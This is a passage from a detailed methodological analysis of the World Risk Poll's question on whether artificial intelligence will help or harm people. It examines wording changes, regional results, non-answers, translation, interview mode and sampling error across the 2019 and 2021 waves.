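# The World Risk Poll's question about artificial intelligence: what it can and cannot measure

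## What did the World Risk Poll ask about AI, and what did it find?

The World Risk Poll is an international survey of the risks people worry about and the harm they have suffered from them. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that works on safety, commissions the poll, and the polling company Gallup carries it out every two years. In 2019 and 2021, Gallup asked people in more than a hundred countries whether artificial intelligence (AI) would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The answers have since appeared in academic papers, online charts and the Foundation's publicity.

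The question on AI was one item in a long interview about other things. Gallup runs the World Risk Poll as a module of about ten minutes within a much larger survey, the Gallup World Poll. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2024 Report Methodology* (2024), the World Poll typically surveys at least 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each country. Gallup interviews them by telephone in Northern America, Western Europe, the richer parts of Asia and the Gulf states, and in person at home in most other places. The foundation's *Talking Risk* (2019), a report on how Gallup developed the first questionnaire, gives the length of the whole interview as about an hour face to face and about 25 minutes by telephone.

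The World Risk Poll has had four waves, or rounds of interviewing, and 570,475 interviews across them. The totals below come from Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026).

| Wave (year of interviews) | Interviews | Countries and territories | Question on whether AI will help or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 154,195 | 142 | Yes, in a list of three technologies |
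| 2021 | 125,911 | 121 | Yes, as a separate question |
| 2023 | 146,910 | 142 | None in the published list |
| 2025 | 143,459 | 140 | None in the published list |

The 2021 wave is smaller because the pandemic kept Gallup out of some countries. The Foundation labels its recent reports by year of publication, so "World Risk Poll 2024" refers to interviews from 2023.

### How the question took shape

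Gallup's first draft, from late 2018, asked about AI differently. AI was one of eight subjects, which also included pesticides, radiation from mobile phones, climate change and self-driving vehicles. The interviewer first asked how much the respondent knew about each: a lot, a little or nothing at all. People who said they knew at least a little then rated how harmful it could be to people in their country, on a four-point scale from "very harmful" to "not harmful at all". A further question covered harm to the respondent personally.

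Gallup tested the draft in cognitive interviews, which examine how people understand a question and arrive at an answer. It interviewed 90 people in eight countries. The questionnaire was too long, and respondents with little education had trouble with the technology items. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup recommended a shorter list, simple explanations and simpler answers, and it combined the three questions.

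The final version therefore doesn't measure how much a respondent knows about AI or how bad the harm might be. It does ask respondents to weigh harm against help, whereas the draft asked only about harm.

### The two wordings

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) reproduces both versions. In 2019 the interviewer asked whether each of three things would "mostly HELP or mostly HARM people in this country" in the next 20 years. The first two were genetically modified food and nuclear power for electricity. The third was "machines or robots that can think and make decisions", which the interviewer explained people often call artificial intelligence.

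In 2021 the Foundation dropped food and nuclear power and gave AI a question of its own. The new question first states that machines or robots now exist that think and decide "on their own", and that people often call them artificial intelligence. It then offers the same choice between help and harm as in 2019, for the same country and the same 20-year period. Respondents in 2019 were not explicitly told that such machines already exist or that they act independently, so any comparison of the two waves has to account for the change in wording. The neighbouring questions changed too. In the published list for 2021, the AI question comes straight after one about riding in a car with no human driver, which 65% of respondents said they would not feel safe doing.

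The possible answers were the same in both waves: mostly help, mostly harm, neither, "don't have an opinion", "don't know" and a refusal. The first three are views about AI, and the last three are non-answers. The printed question names only help and harm, and the published list does not show which options interviewers read aloud, so respondents may have had to volunteer any other answer.

The 2021 questionnaire includes a reply for interviewers to give if a respondent asks what thinking machines are: "Please think about how you understand this issue." The interviewer then invites the respondent to say so if they have no opinion. Gallup tells its interviewers to keep to the script, so respondents who asked for an explanation of AI got none beyond the opening sentence.

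### The results in 2021

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) found that 39% of respondents worldwide said AI would mostly help people in their country and 28% said it would mostly harm them, a net score ("mostly help" minus "mostly harm") of 11 points. Another 2% said neither. Another 30%, slightly more than the share who expected harm, gave no view: 22% had no opinion, and 8% did not know or refused to answer. Men were more likely than women to say "mostly help" (42% compared with 35%) and about as likely to say "mostly harm" (27% compared with 29%).

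The regions differed far more than the sexes did.

| Region, 2021 | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57 | 13 | +44 |
| Northern/Western Europe | 48 | 27 | +21 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 43 | 26 | +17 |
| Eastern Europe | 38 | 27 | +11 |
| Southern Europe | 44 | 35 | +9 |
| Southeastern Asia | 33 | 27 | +6 |
| Central Asia | 33 | 28 | +5 |
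| Middle East | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Northern America | 33 | 34 | −1 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 30 | 34 | −4 |
| Southern Asia | 31 | 36 | −5 |
| Central/Western Africa | 30 | 37 | −7 |
| Northern Africa | 23 | 33 | −10 |
| Southern Africa | 24 | 37 | −13 |
| Eastern Africa | 22 | 51 | −29 |

Eastern Africa was the only region where more than half of respondents expected AI to do mostly harm. The share was 62% in Tanzania and 57% in both Kenya and Uganda. South Korea had the highest net score ("mostly help" minus "mostly harm") of any country, at 55 points, with 70% of respondents answering "mostly help" and 15% "mostly harm". Japan, Finland and Sweden followed. The United States was close to even, with 32% answering "mostly help" and 34% "mostly harm".

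The middle of the table calls for some caution because the Foundation's own report describes it inconsistently. The executive summary puts Southern Asia among the regions more likely to expect harm, and Central and Southeastern Asia among those leaning towards help. The chapter on AI describes the two answers as about equally common in all three regions, where the gaps are five or six points.

The global result depends heavily on China. Worldwide, 39% of people expected AI to mostly help and 28% expected it to mostly harm, an 11-point lead for "mostly help". Gallup could not ask about discrimination in China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so Lloyd's Register Foundation left those three countries out when it compared people who had experienced discrimination with people who had not. In the remaining countries, the lead almost disappears: people who had experienced discrimination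 split 35% to 35% between help and harm, and those who had not split 33% to 32%. Most of the difference must come from China, which has by far the largest population of the three and where 56% expected help and 13% harm. The Foundation notes that China's size has a major effect on the global results, but the headline figures are usually quoted without that caveat.

Answers also differed by internet access and religion. Among people with internet access, 44% said that AI would mostly help, compared with 28% of those without. People who called religion important in their daily lives were about evenly divided, with 32% expecting AI mostly to help and 34% expecting it mostly to harm. Among those who did not, 48% expected help and 21% expected harm. The religious gap remained among people with both internet access and education beyond secondary school: 47% of the religious and 64% of the others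 expected AI mostly to help.

The global result for 2019 was similar. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), an academic paper on public attitudes to AI, reports 41% for help and 30% for harm. The Foundation's 2021 report gives 40% and 30% because it counts only countries that took part in both waves.

### When the series stops

The published question lists don't make clear when Gallup last asked about AI. The lists for 2023 and 2025 include no AI question, but a note under the 2019 item in the same document gives "2023, 2021" as the years the question was repeated.

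The note is very probably a mistake. The document also attaches the year 2023 to the 2021 question on internet use, which is not on the 2023 list either. Our World in Data (2023), a website that publishes charts of global statistics, has a series on the AI question that covers only 2019 and 2021. The site last updated its description of the series in May 2026. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Data* says that the Foundation has released all of its 2023 data, so the site could have added a third year of answers if the question had been asked that year. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *About the Poll* gives the subjects of the 2024 reports as severe weather and climate resilience, workplace safety and waste management, and assigns AI to "previous Polls".

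The poll probably asked about AI in only two waves, 2019 and 2021. Checking the variables in the 2023 data file would settle the question. While preparing the 2023 wave, Lloyd's Register Foundation asked outsiders in *The next Poll* which questions it might drop for one round and bring back in 2025. The 2025 list has no AI question.

Every answer in the series therefore predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the public argument about AI that followed. Gallup's 2026 World Poll, in partnership with Microsoft, includes a new set of questions about AI awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho introduce them in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, where they write that "no standardized global data exist yet" on how people think about AI. Gallup had, however, already asked the help-or-harm question worldwide twice.

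### What others have made of the figures

The 2021 figures are still in circulation, often simplified. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Will AI help or harm us?* (2023), the Foundation and the publisher Visual Capitalist placed countries on a scale from most sceptical to most optimistic, using the ratio of "help" to "harm" answers. This ratio excludes non-answers and can order countries differently from the net score. Finland (67% help, 19% harm) has a higher net score than Sweden (58% help, 14% harm), but Sweden has the higher ratio.

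Our World in Data keeps the non-answers but merges "don't have an opinion" with "don't know". It also shortens the question to whether AI will "help or harm people in the next 20 years". This leaves out the words "in this country", which showed that respondents were judging AI's effect on their own country.

Other uses of the results add interpretations that the question did not test. Lloyd's Register Foundation announced the 2021 results under the title *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, though the interviewers had not asked about trust. In the Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*, Sarah Cumbers, then its director of evidence and insight, suggested that people in some countries may see AI as a way of reinforcing existing biases and discriminatory power structures. That may be right, but the poll had no follow-up question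 about people's reasons.

Academics have also over-interpreted the data. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020), in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, used the 2019 wave to draw lessons for the use of AI in public services, which the question does not mention. The Oxford Internet Institute announced their finding in *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI finds new Oxford study* as a contrast between a worried West and a less worried East. The 2021 results do not fit that contrast well, because Northern and Western Europe had the second-highest net score of the 15 regions. Pessimism was greatest in Africa, which the contrast leaves out.

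## How much did respondents know about AI, and what do the non-answers mean?

The World Risk Poll did not measure how much its respondents knew about AI. In both waves, interviewers asked everyone the help-or-harm question without first asking whether they had heard of AI. The interviewers described AI only as machines or robots that can think and make decisions, and in 2021 their script included no explanation to give anyone who asked for one.

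In its report on the 2021 wave, Lloyd's Register Foundation warned that people's understanding of AI "may vary widely", and that they could interpret the poll's broad description of AI differently depending on their experience of it, or lack of experience. The poll had no awareness question, so nobody can separate the answers of people who knew what AI was from the answers of people who did not.

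Many people with little exposure to AI seem to have chosen help or harm instead of saying "don't know". The figures for those two answers therefore probably include some people who knew nothing about the subject.

### Answers from people who knew little

Internet access is the nearest thing to a measure of familiarity in the 2021 results.

| 2021, worldwide | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) | No opinion (%) | Don't know or refused (%) |
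|---|---|---|---|---|
| With internet access | 44 | 26 | 22 | 5 |
| Without internet access | 28 | 32 | 23 | 15 |

People without access were three times as likely to say "don't know" or refuse. Even so, 60% of them chose help or harm, compared with 70% of people with access. Those without access were also more pessimistic, so low familiarity probably affected the balance between help and harm answers as well as the number of non-answers.

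Between regions, the link between internet use and willingness to answer is weaker still.

| Region, 2021 | Used the internet in past 30 days (%) | Chose help or harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Central/Western Africa | 27 | 67 |
| Eastern Africa | 29 | 73 |
| Southern Asia | 31 | 67 |
| Northern Africa | 55 | 56 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 93 | 69 |
| Northern America | 93 | 67 |

Eastern Africans were more likely to take a side than Northern Americans, although fewer than a third of Eastern Africans had been online in the past month. Even if every internet user in Eastern Africa chose help or harm, they would account for only 29 of the 73 percentage points for people who took a side. The other 44 points would have to come from people who had not been online, which means about three in five of them took a side.

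Someone who is offline may still have heard of AI on the radio or from a neighbour, so a direct measure of awareness is more useful. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how much they had heard or read about AI. Across those countries, a median of 34% had heard a lot, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). The share who had heard a lot tended to be higher in richer countries (its correlation with GDP per person was 0.81).

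Pew also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned, more excited or equally both. The last column below adds up the three answers.

| Country, 2025 | Heard a lot (%) | Heard a little (%) | Heard nothing (%) | Gave a view on concern or excitement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53 | 36 | 11 | 99 |
| United States | 47 | 48 | 5 | 98 |
| South Africa | 30 | 31 | 34 | 90 |
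| South Korea | 21 | 57 | 21 | 99 |
| Indonesia | 18 | 36 | 43 | 95 |
| Nigeria | 17 | 44 | 32 | 80 |
| India | 14 | 32 | 35 | 74 |
| Kenya | 12 | 36 | 49 | 91 |

Half of Kenyan adults said they had heard nothing at all about AI, yet 91% said how they felt about it. At least 40% of Kenyan adults must therefore have done both. In Indonesia the figure is at least 38%. "Equally concerned and excited" is an easy answer for a person with no view, and some of these people will have chosen it for that reason.

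In India, by contrast, about a quarter of adults gave no view on concern or excitement, and almost a fifth did not answer the question about awareness. The Pew Research Center (2025) notes that in a few countries people who knew less about AI were less likely to respond. *AI awareness around the world* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) adds that in some of these countries people with less education were also less likely to respond. People unfamiliar with AI give no answer in some places and an opinion in others, so the non-answer rate is a poor guide to what a population knows.

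Kenya also took part in the World Risk Poll in 2021, when 57% of respondents expected AI to do mostly harm. That is more than the share of Kenyan adults who had heard anything about AI in 2025. The two surveys drew different samples, and the World Risk Poll includes people as young as 15, so the gap of a few points proves little by itself. But awareness was probably lower in 2021 than in 2025. If so, many of the Kenyans who expected harm first heard of AI from the interviewer's question.

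### Robots or lost jobs?

Those people may have been reacting to the description itself. A person who knows nothing else about AI has to judge "machines or robots" that decide things on their own, and that can sound alarming. In 2021, the preceding question, about driverless cars, may have added to the alarm.

The other possible explanation, which Lloyd's Register Foundation favours, is that people in poorer countries expected to lose from the technology. The Foundation argues that people in countries that lead in a technology tend to welcome it because they can expect to share in the growth it brings. People in countries that adopt it late, only as customers, may feel the disruption more than the benefit. It adds that this may be especially common where few people have education beyond secondary school, since many may fear that machines will take their jobs.

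The Foundation took this argument from earlier research on technology and automation. The 2019 answers, which Neudert and colleagues broke down by occupation, give it some support. More construction and manufacturing workers expected harm than help (42% to 35%), while more executives and officials expected help than harm (47% to 36%). However, more farmers and fishers also expected help than harm (38% to 28%). The averages give more weight to populous countries, so the farmers' optimism may largely reflect answers from China. Fear for jobs is certainly widespread now, as Lippert (2026) reports from a Pew survey of 37 countries in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*.

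Two pieces of evidence, neither strong, suggest that the description affected answers. Neudert and colleagues calculated that in 2019, before the Foundation added the words "on their own", Africans as a whole leaned towards help, by 41% to 31%. Two years later all four African regions leaned towards harm. A settled fear of unemployment is unlikely to appear that quickly, though the wording was not the only thing that changed between the waves. The second piece of evidence is a Pew survey that asked about AI in daily life and did not force a choice between two sides. In that survey 31% of Kenyans were mainly concerned, slightly below the median of 34%. Opinion may have shifted in the four years between the 2021 poll and Pew's survey.

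Both explanations can also be true of the same answer. A woman in rural Tanzania who has never heard of artificial intelligence can work out that a machine able to think might do her work, and her answer is then a sincere expectation about her country. But she is judging the machine the interviewer described, so her answer is weak evidence of her view of the AI that existed in 2021. To separate the two explanations, Gallup would have had to give different descriptions to random halves of the sample or ask people why they answered as they did, and the published questionnaire includes neither.

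### Two kinds of non-answer

In 2021, 22% of respondents had no opinion and 8% did not know or refused to answer. "No opinion" was equally common among people with and without internet access, but "don't know" was three times as common among people without it. The pattern was the same across occupations in 2019, when 3% of professionals and 17% of farmers answered "don't know". "Don't know" seems to be partly a sign of unfamiliarity with AI. "No opinion" looks more like a habit in how people answer surveys, or a real lack of a view among people who may know the subject well enough.

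This is a reason to keep the two apart, but several users of the data have not. Our World in Data (2023) adds them together. Neudert and colleagues report only four categories for 2019 (harm, help, "neither" and "do not know"), which add up to 100% in every region. The 2019 questionnaire also allowed "don't have an opinion", so those answers must be in one of the four. They are very probably under "neither", which ranges from 12% to 21% by region in their table but got only 2% worldwide in 2021. If so, their table presents many non-answers as a judgement that AI will neither help nor harm.

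The share of non-answers also depends on which answers the questionnaire allows. For both the AI question and the question about riding in a driverless car, 8% of respondents did not know or refused to answer. Another 22% said they had no opinion about AI, but the car question had no code for that answer, according to the question list from Lloyd's Register Foundation. This accounts for the whole difference in non-answers between the two questions. Some of the 22% might have chosen a side if the AI question had also lacked that code. But a ride in a car is also much easier to imagine than the effect of AI on a country over 20 years, and the poll can't be used to tell how much each factor contributed. The non-answer series for the two questions in the charts at Our World in Data (2023) are not comparable, because only the AI series includes "no opinion" answers.

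### The arithmetic

With 30% of answers missing, the headline result depends on what an analyst does with them.

| Treatment of the 2021 world result | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 39 | 28 | +11 |
| Drop non-answers and "neither" | 58 | 42 | +16 |
| Split non-answers like the answers of people without internet access | 53 | 44 | +9 |
| Count all non-answers as help | 69 | 28 | +41 |
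| Count all non-answers as harm | 39 | 58 | −19 |

The second row comes from dividing 39 by 67, the total who chose a side, and is correct for those people. Anyone who writes that 58% of the world expects AI to help is presenting a minority as a majority, and assuming without saying so that people who gave no view would have split the same way as those who did.

The last two rows are outer limits, and the truth is unlikely to be near either of them. The lead of help over harm would disappear only if a little over two-thirds of the people who gave non-answers leaned towards harm. Even people without internet access leaned that way by only 53 to 47 when they took a side. So the small global lead for help probably does not depend on the non-answers, though it depends heavily on China. Many of the people who said they had no opinion presumably had no unstated leaning towards help or harm.

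Only two of the 15 regions pass the same test. A region's net score, ignoring its sign, must be larger than the share of people who did not choose a side. Otherwise, the missing answers could change which side leads. Eastern Asia passes with a net score of +44 and 30% who did not choose, and Eastern Africa passes with −29 and 27%. Northern and Western Europe narrowly fails, at +21 and 25%. In Northern Africa, harm leads by 10 points, but 44% did not choose.

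Non-answers can also create differences between countries where opinion is nearly the same. Finland and Iceland are the clearest case.

| Country, 2021 | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) | Non-answers (%) | Help-to-harm ratio | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 67 | 19 | 14 | 3.5 | +48 |
| Iceland | 48 | 14 | 36 | 3.4 | +34 |

Among people who took a side, 78% of Finns and 77% of Icelanders expected AI to help. The 14-point gap between the countries' net scores comes almost entirely from Icelanders who gave no view, so it would be wrong to describe Icelanders as warier of AI than Finns. Using the ratio alone would also mislead, because it leaves out the more than one-third of Icelanders who did not commit themselves. Lack of internet access can hardly explain their non-answers. In Germany, the published figures (59% help, 20% harm, 11% non-answers) leave about 10%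 for "neither", five times the world figure, so interviewers may not have handled the unlisted answers in the same way everywhere.

### What Gallup learned later

Gallup again examined what people understand by AI when it prepared new questions for its 2026 World Poll. In November and December 2025, it held cognitive interviews with 48 AI users and non-users in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

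The interviewers first asked participants what AI meant, without prompting them. Lau and Nugroho report that participants mostly talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the predictive systems that businesses use. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". The interviewers then tested definitions. An abstract one, which described AI as enabling computers to do things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped. Gallup chose a definition that listed common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and named tools familiar in each country.

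The rejected definition is close to the one in the World Risk Poll. Both explain AI by comparing it to thought, and neither includes an example. The chatbot finding cannot be applied to 2021, though, because ChatGPT did not exist then. The Foundation supposed at the time that many people knew AI mainly from phone assistants such as Siri, but it did not test this in the poll.

Gallup also added an awareness question, so that people who have never heard of AI skip the questions about use and attitudes. It still asks those questions of people who know of AI but don't use it, because many of them gave reasoned answers in the interviews. One Indian non-user, for example, explained that the tools improve as they receive more training data. Lau and Nugroho treat this as an early impression and say that Gallup will monitor how well non-users understand the questions. The interviews lend some support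 to the 2021 answers of people who had heard of AI but not used it, but none to the answers of people who had not heard of it.

The draft question that asked whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried" about the future drew the most thoughtful responses and the most resistance. One woman in India called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A participant in Britain was not personally worried but was concerned about jobs for people early in their careers. Others distinguished between AI as it is now and what it might become. Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. The World Risk Poll similarly asks people to choose between two sides, help and harm. Forty-eight interviews cannot show how common such reactions are, and none took place in Eastern Africa, where the 2021 results are hardest to interpret.

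The first results from the new questions came out in September 2026 and cover 37 of a planned 140 countries. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, found more optimism than concern overall, but high levels of worry in Western countries. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that 81% of people in the median country knew of AI tools. Frequent users trusted AI more and worried less, but Diego-Rosell told Gault that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs". To help explain the gap between people with and without internet access, the Foundation suggested that routine use of phone assistants makes people more comfortable with AI, but the same doubt applies to that suggestion.

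The closest successor to the help-or-harm question is about AI's effect on the respondent's country. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 18 of the 37 countries, a majority of adults who are aware of AI expect that effect to be positive. In a country with median awareness, about 62% of aware adults would have to be positive to make up half of all adults. The 2021 percentages, by contrast, include everyone Gallup interviewed, whether or not they had heard of AI.

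## Can the answers be compared across countries and years?

Lloyd's Register Foundation's guide for readers, *Understanding the Poll*, explains that representative samples allow comparisons between countries, but warns that "only some comparisons are possible". It doesn't list them. With the AI question, people usually want to rank countries or compare 2019 with 2021. The Foundation's report on the 2021 results, *A Digital World* (2022), does both. Such comparisons assume that different answers reflect different opinions, but Gallup asked the question in more than a hundred languages, by telephone in some countries and face to face in others, and the wording changed between the two waves.

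### One question in a hundred languages

Gallup writes master questionnaires in six languages, and in most countries its local partners translate the English one. For the 2021 wave, Lloyd's Register Foundation (2022) describes two procedures that partners could use for a new question. In one, two translators work independently and a third person, with some knowledge of survey research, settles the differences. In the other, one translator writes a draft and a second, who knows survey methods, reviews and revises it.

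Two independent translators are more likely than a translator and a reviewer to expose a term that has no settled equivalent. If the two translators choose different words for "artificial intelligence", someone has to decide between them, while a reviewer of a finished draft can accept its term without considering alternatives. But neither procedure reveals what respondents will understand, since both translators may pick the same dictionary term, which a farmer may never have heard.

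The documented translation rules were stricter for 2019 than for 2021. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) describes two methods, both of which included back-translation, where a translator checks the new version by translating it back into the original language. All the translators also used the same notes on what particular questions meant. The Foundation mentions neither safeguard for 2021. Back-translation catches mistakes, but it would do little to detect an unfamiliar term, because a literal translation of "artificial intelligence" comes back as "artificial intelligence" whether or not anybody uses the phrase.

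The description of thinking machines helped because respondents did not have to know the term "artificial intelligence". The description helped more in 2019, when people judged the described machines directly and the term was only another name for them. In 2021 the description moved to an opening sentence and the question itself was about "artificial intelligence", so an odd or unfamiliar translation of the term could have had more influence that year.

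The question list from Lloyd's Register Foundation gives the wording only in English, so readers cannot use it to check which terms the translators chose. One Swahili term for AI, *akili bandia*, contains a word that also means "fake". If the translators used this term, it might have raised the share of people who answered "mostly harm" in Tanzania (62%) and Kenya (57%), where Gallup used Swahili. But the Swahili wording can't fully explain the results in Eastern Africa, because the share was also 57% in Uganda, where Gallup interviewed in English, Luganda, Ateso and Runyankole.

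Gallup's early testing is of little help with AI in particular. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, the cognitive interviews covered nine languages, but none took place in Eastern Asia or Eastern Africa, the most optimistic and most pessimistic regions in 2021. The clearest warning, reported in the Foundation's *Talking Risk*, was that many respondents took a "self-driving vehicle" to be one that they drove themselves. Gallup's later question on the subject specifies that no human is driving.

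*Talking Risk* gives no such example for AI. It reports only that some people with less education found AI a challenging concept in a trial run of 90 interviews. Gallup still kept the draft's description of AI for the 2019 question. For 2021, Gallup again tested new questions in eight countries, but the Foundation's account of that work gives no results for the reworded AI question.

### By telephone or at the door

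In 2021 Gallup interviewed people by telephone in 69 countries and face to face in 52. Gallup normally telephones only where almost everyone has a phone, so the survey mode closely followed geography and income. The table shows the mode and the response rate alongside the net score.

| Region, 2021 | Countries interviewed by telephone | Median response rate (%) | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
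| Eastern Asia | 5 of 6 | 5.5 | +44 |
| Northern/Western Europe | 16 of 16 | 4 | +21 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 2 of 2 | 6.5 | +17 |
| Eastern Europe | 8 of 10 | 7 | +11 |
| Southern Europe | 11 of 12 | 8.5 | +9 |
| Southeastern Asia | 6 of 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Central Asia | 0 of 6 | 61.5 | +5 |
| Middle East | 6 of 8 | 30 | 0 |
| Northern America | 2 of 2 | 6 | −1 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8 of 18 | 28.5 | −4 |
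| Southern Asia | 1 of 6 | 68 | −5 |
| Central/Western Africa | 1 of 13 | 69 | −7 |
| Northern Africa | 2 of 4 | 31 | −10 |
| Southern Africa | 0 of 2 | 86 | −13 |
| Eastern Africa | 1 of 7 | 67 | −29 |

(The Foundation's regional table counts five telephone countries in the Middle East. Its country list has six, which is the number needed to reach 69.)

Gallup interviewed people by telephone in all ten of the countries with the highest net scores, including South Korea, and face to face in 22 of 26 African countries. If being interviewed by telephone made people slightly more likely to answer "mostly help", rich countries would appear more optimistic than poor ones even if they weren't. Statistical adjustment can do little to separate the effect of interview method from a real difference between rich and poor countries, because the poll has so few rich countries with face-to-face interviews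 and so few poor ones with telephone interviews. To measure the effect of interview method, Gallup would have to randomly assign people within one country to telephone or face-to-face interviews.

Interview mode cannot explain all the differences in net score. Gallup interviewed both South Koreans and Americans by telephone, yet their net scores were +55 and −2. Central Asia, where all interviews were face-to-face, scored 34 points above Eastern Africa, where only Mauritius was surveyed by telephone. The gap between Finland and Tanzania was at least 85 points, far more than any plausible mode effect. But mode could explain a gap as small as the four points between Southern Europe and Central Asia.

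Response rates are a separate problem. A low rate makes a result wrong only if the people who took part would answer differently from those who did not. The error in a percentage is roughly the share of people who did not take part, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' answers. If those who took part were five points more likely to answer "mostly help", the result would be 4.8 points too high at a response rate of 4% and 0.7 points too high at 86%. Gallup weights each sample by age and sex, and by education or social position where it has reliable figures, but this removes only the part of the error that is explained by those traits. People who agree to a long call from a pollster may well be more at ease with technology than their neighbours of the same age and schooling, and the poll does not measure this.

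The same person might answer differently by telephone than face to face. The telephone interview is much shorter, and the interviewer cannot see when someone looks puzzled. Survey researchers have found in experiments that people put somewhat less effort into long telephone interviews and say "no opinion" more readily. But Gallup has reported that item non-response (questions left unanswered) was not a significant problem by telephone.

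The regional figures partly fit Gallup's finding. Between 21% and 40% of people chose neither help nor harm in the eight regions where interviews were mostly by telephone, compared with 27% to 39% in the six where they were mostly face-to-face. But people in the telephone regions were generally more likely to be online and to have come across AI, so one might have expected fewer of them to avoid the choice. Telephone interviewing could therefore have slightly raised the share who chose neither, even though the rates are similar. Gallup's finding also concerns whether people answer, and the interview method can change which side they choose as well.

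### From 2019 to 2021

The world result barely changed between the waves. In the countries that took part in both, "mostly help" fell from 40% to 39% and "mostly harm" from 30% to 28%. These figures are rounded, so the actual fall in "mostly help" could be anything from almost zero to almost two points.

Because of the pandemic, 36 of the 119 countries in both waves switched from face-to-face interviews in 2019 to telephone interviews in 2021, including China, Brazil, Russia and Mexico. In Eastern Europe, where most countries switched, the median response rate fell from 47% to 7%. The wording of the AI question and the questions around it also changed.

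Gallup also changed its weighting in 2021, when it began correcting all face-to-face samples for unequal chances of selection at each stage of sampling, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. In 2019, Gallup had corrected only for household size before matching the sample to population figures. So even in the 83 countries that kept the same mode, the results from the two years are not perfectly comparable.

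It is also unclear whether interviewers in 2021 invited everyone to say if they had no opinion. In the question list, this invitation is part of a reply to respondents who ask what thinking machines are. In the questionnaire printed in *A Digital World*, it comes at the end of the question itself. If everyone heard it, some of the 22% who gave no opinion were responding to the invitation. That would make the figure harder to compare with any wave or survey that lacked it.

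The Foundation notes that telephone surveys miss people without telephones, but it expects Gallup's sampling and weighting to correct for much of this. Only 28% of people without internet access expected AI to mostly help. If people without telephones have similar views, missing them would have raised the share answering "mostly help" in the countries that switched to telephone interviews. The Foundation does not discuss whether people answer the same question differently by telephone.

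The published data would allow a rough test of whether the switch in survey mode affected the answers. An analyst could compare the change in answers from 2019 to 2021 in the 36 countries that switched modes with the change in the 83 that did not. Both groups were asked the question with the new wording, so if the wording affected them equally, any difference between the two changes would point to the mode. The test would be rough because most of the countries that switched are in Eastern and Southern Europe, Latin America and Southeastern Asia, and the difference would also reflect whatever else happened there during the pandemic.

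Africa's swing from "help" in 2019 to "harm" in 2021 already provides nearly half of that test. Interview mode can't explain much of the swing, because Gallup interviewed face to face in nearly all the African countries both times. The new wording, the question about driverless cars that came before the AI question, or a real change of opinion might explain it. The number of African countries surveyed also fell from 39 to 26, and Ethiopia was among those that dropped out. If any of the swing came from the wording or a real change of opinion, answers elsewhere must have moved towards "help" for the world average to stay the same. The flat world average is therefore poor evidence that opinion didn't change.

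### China and any future wave

China matters most to the trend because it has about a fifth of the people aged 15 and over whom the poll represents. A five-point change in the Chinese figure moves the world figure by one point, which is the entire published fall in "mostly help". Gallup interviewed 3,709 people in China face to face in 2019 and 3,500 by mobile phone in 2021. If that switch changed the Chinese figure by only five points, it could have created the world trend or hidden a different one.

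For its 2023 and 2025 surveys in China, Gallup changed its method again, to a web survey of people who had signed up to commercial panels. Gallup did not draw these people at random from the population, and nobody knows what chance each person had of being included, so this is not a probability sample. Gallup set quotas for age, sex, region and education and then weighted the answers, partly by modelling how panel members differ from people in its earlier Chinese surveys. The Foundation warns readers not to treat the resulting intervals as ordinary margins of sampling error.

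Neither of those waves appears to have included the AI question, but if it returned, the web method would make the new answers harder to compare with those from 2021. Everyone on a web panel is online, and in 2021 people with internet access were much more optimistic about AI than people without it. Gallup also removes some web respondents who choose "don't know" too often, which is a sensible check for careless answering, but 28% of Chinese respondents in 2021 had no opinion on AI or did not know. A rise in Chinese optimism, or a fall in non-answers, might therefore come entirely from the new sample. Anyone who revives the question should at least publish the world figure with and without China.

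Gallup has changed its methods in other countries as well. By 2025 it had returned to face-to-face interviews in all 18 countries it covered in Latin America and the Caribbean. A new poll in Brazil or Mexico would use the same interview method as in 2019 but, if the Foundation kept its later question, the same wording as in 2021. In the United States, Gallup still interviews by telephone but now draws its sample from a standing panel that it recruited at random.

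### How big a gap is big enough?

Sampling error is the only error here that a formula can measure. Gallup interviewed 1,005 people in the United States in 2021. Of the respondents, 32% expected AI to mostly help and 34% expected it to mostly harm. Weighting raised the variance of the estimates by a factor of 1.53 (the design effect), so the sample was about as precise as a simple random sample of 660 people.

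The Foundation's margin of error for the United States is 3.8 points, but that applies to a single percentage near 50%. The gap between two answers in the same sample is less certain. Each person can choose only one of them, so when chance raises the share for help it tends to lower the share for harm, and the gap moves by more than either share. With *p₁* and *p₂* for the two shares, *n* for the number of interviews and *D* for the design effect, the 95% margin for the gap is:

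1.96 × √( *D* × [ *p₁* + *p₂* − (*p₁* − *p₂*)² ] / *n* )

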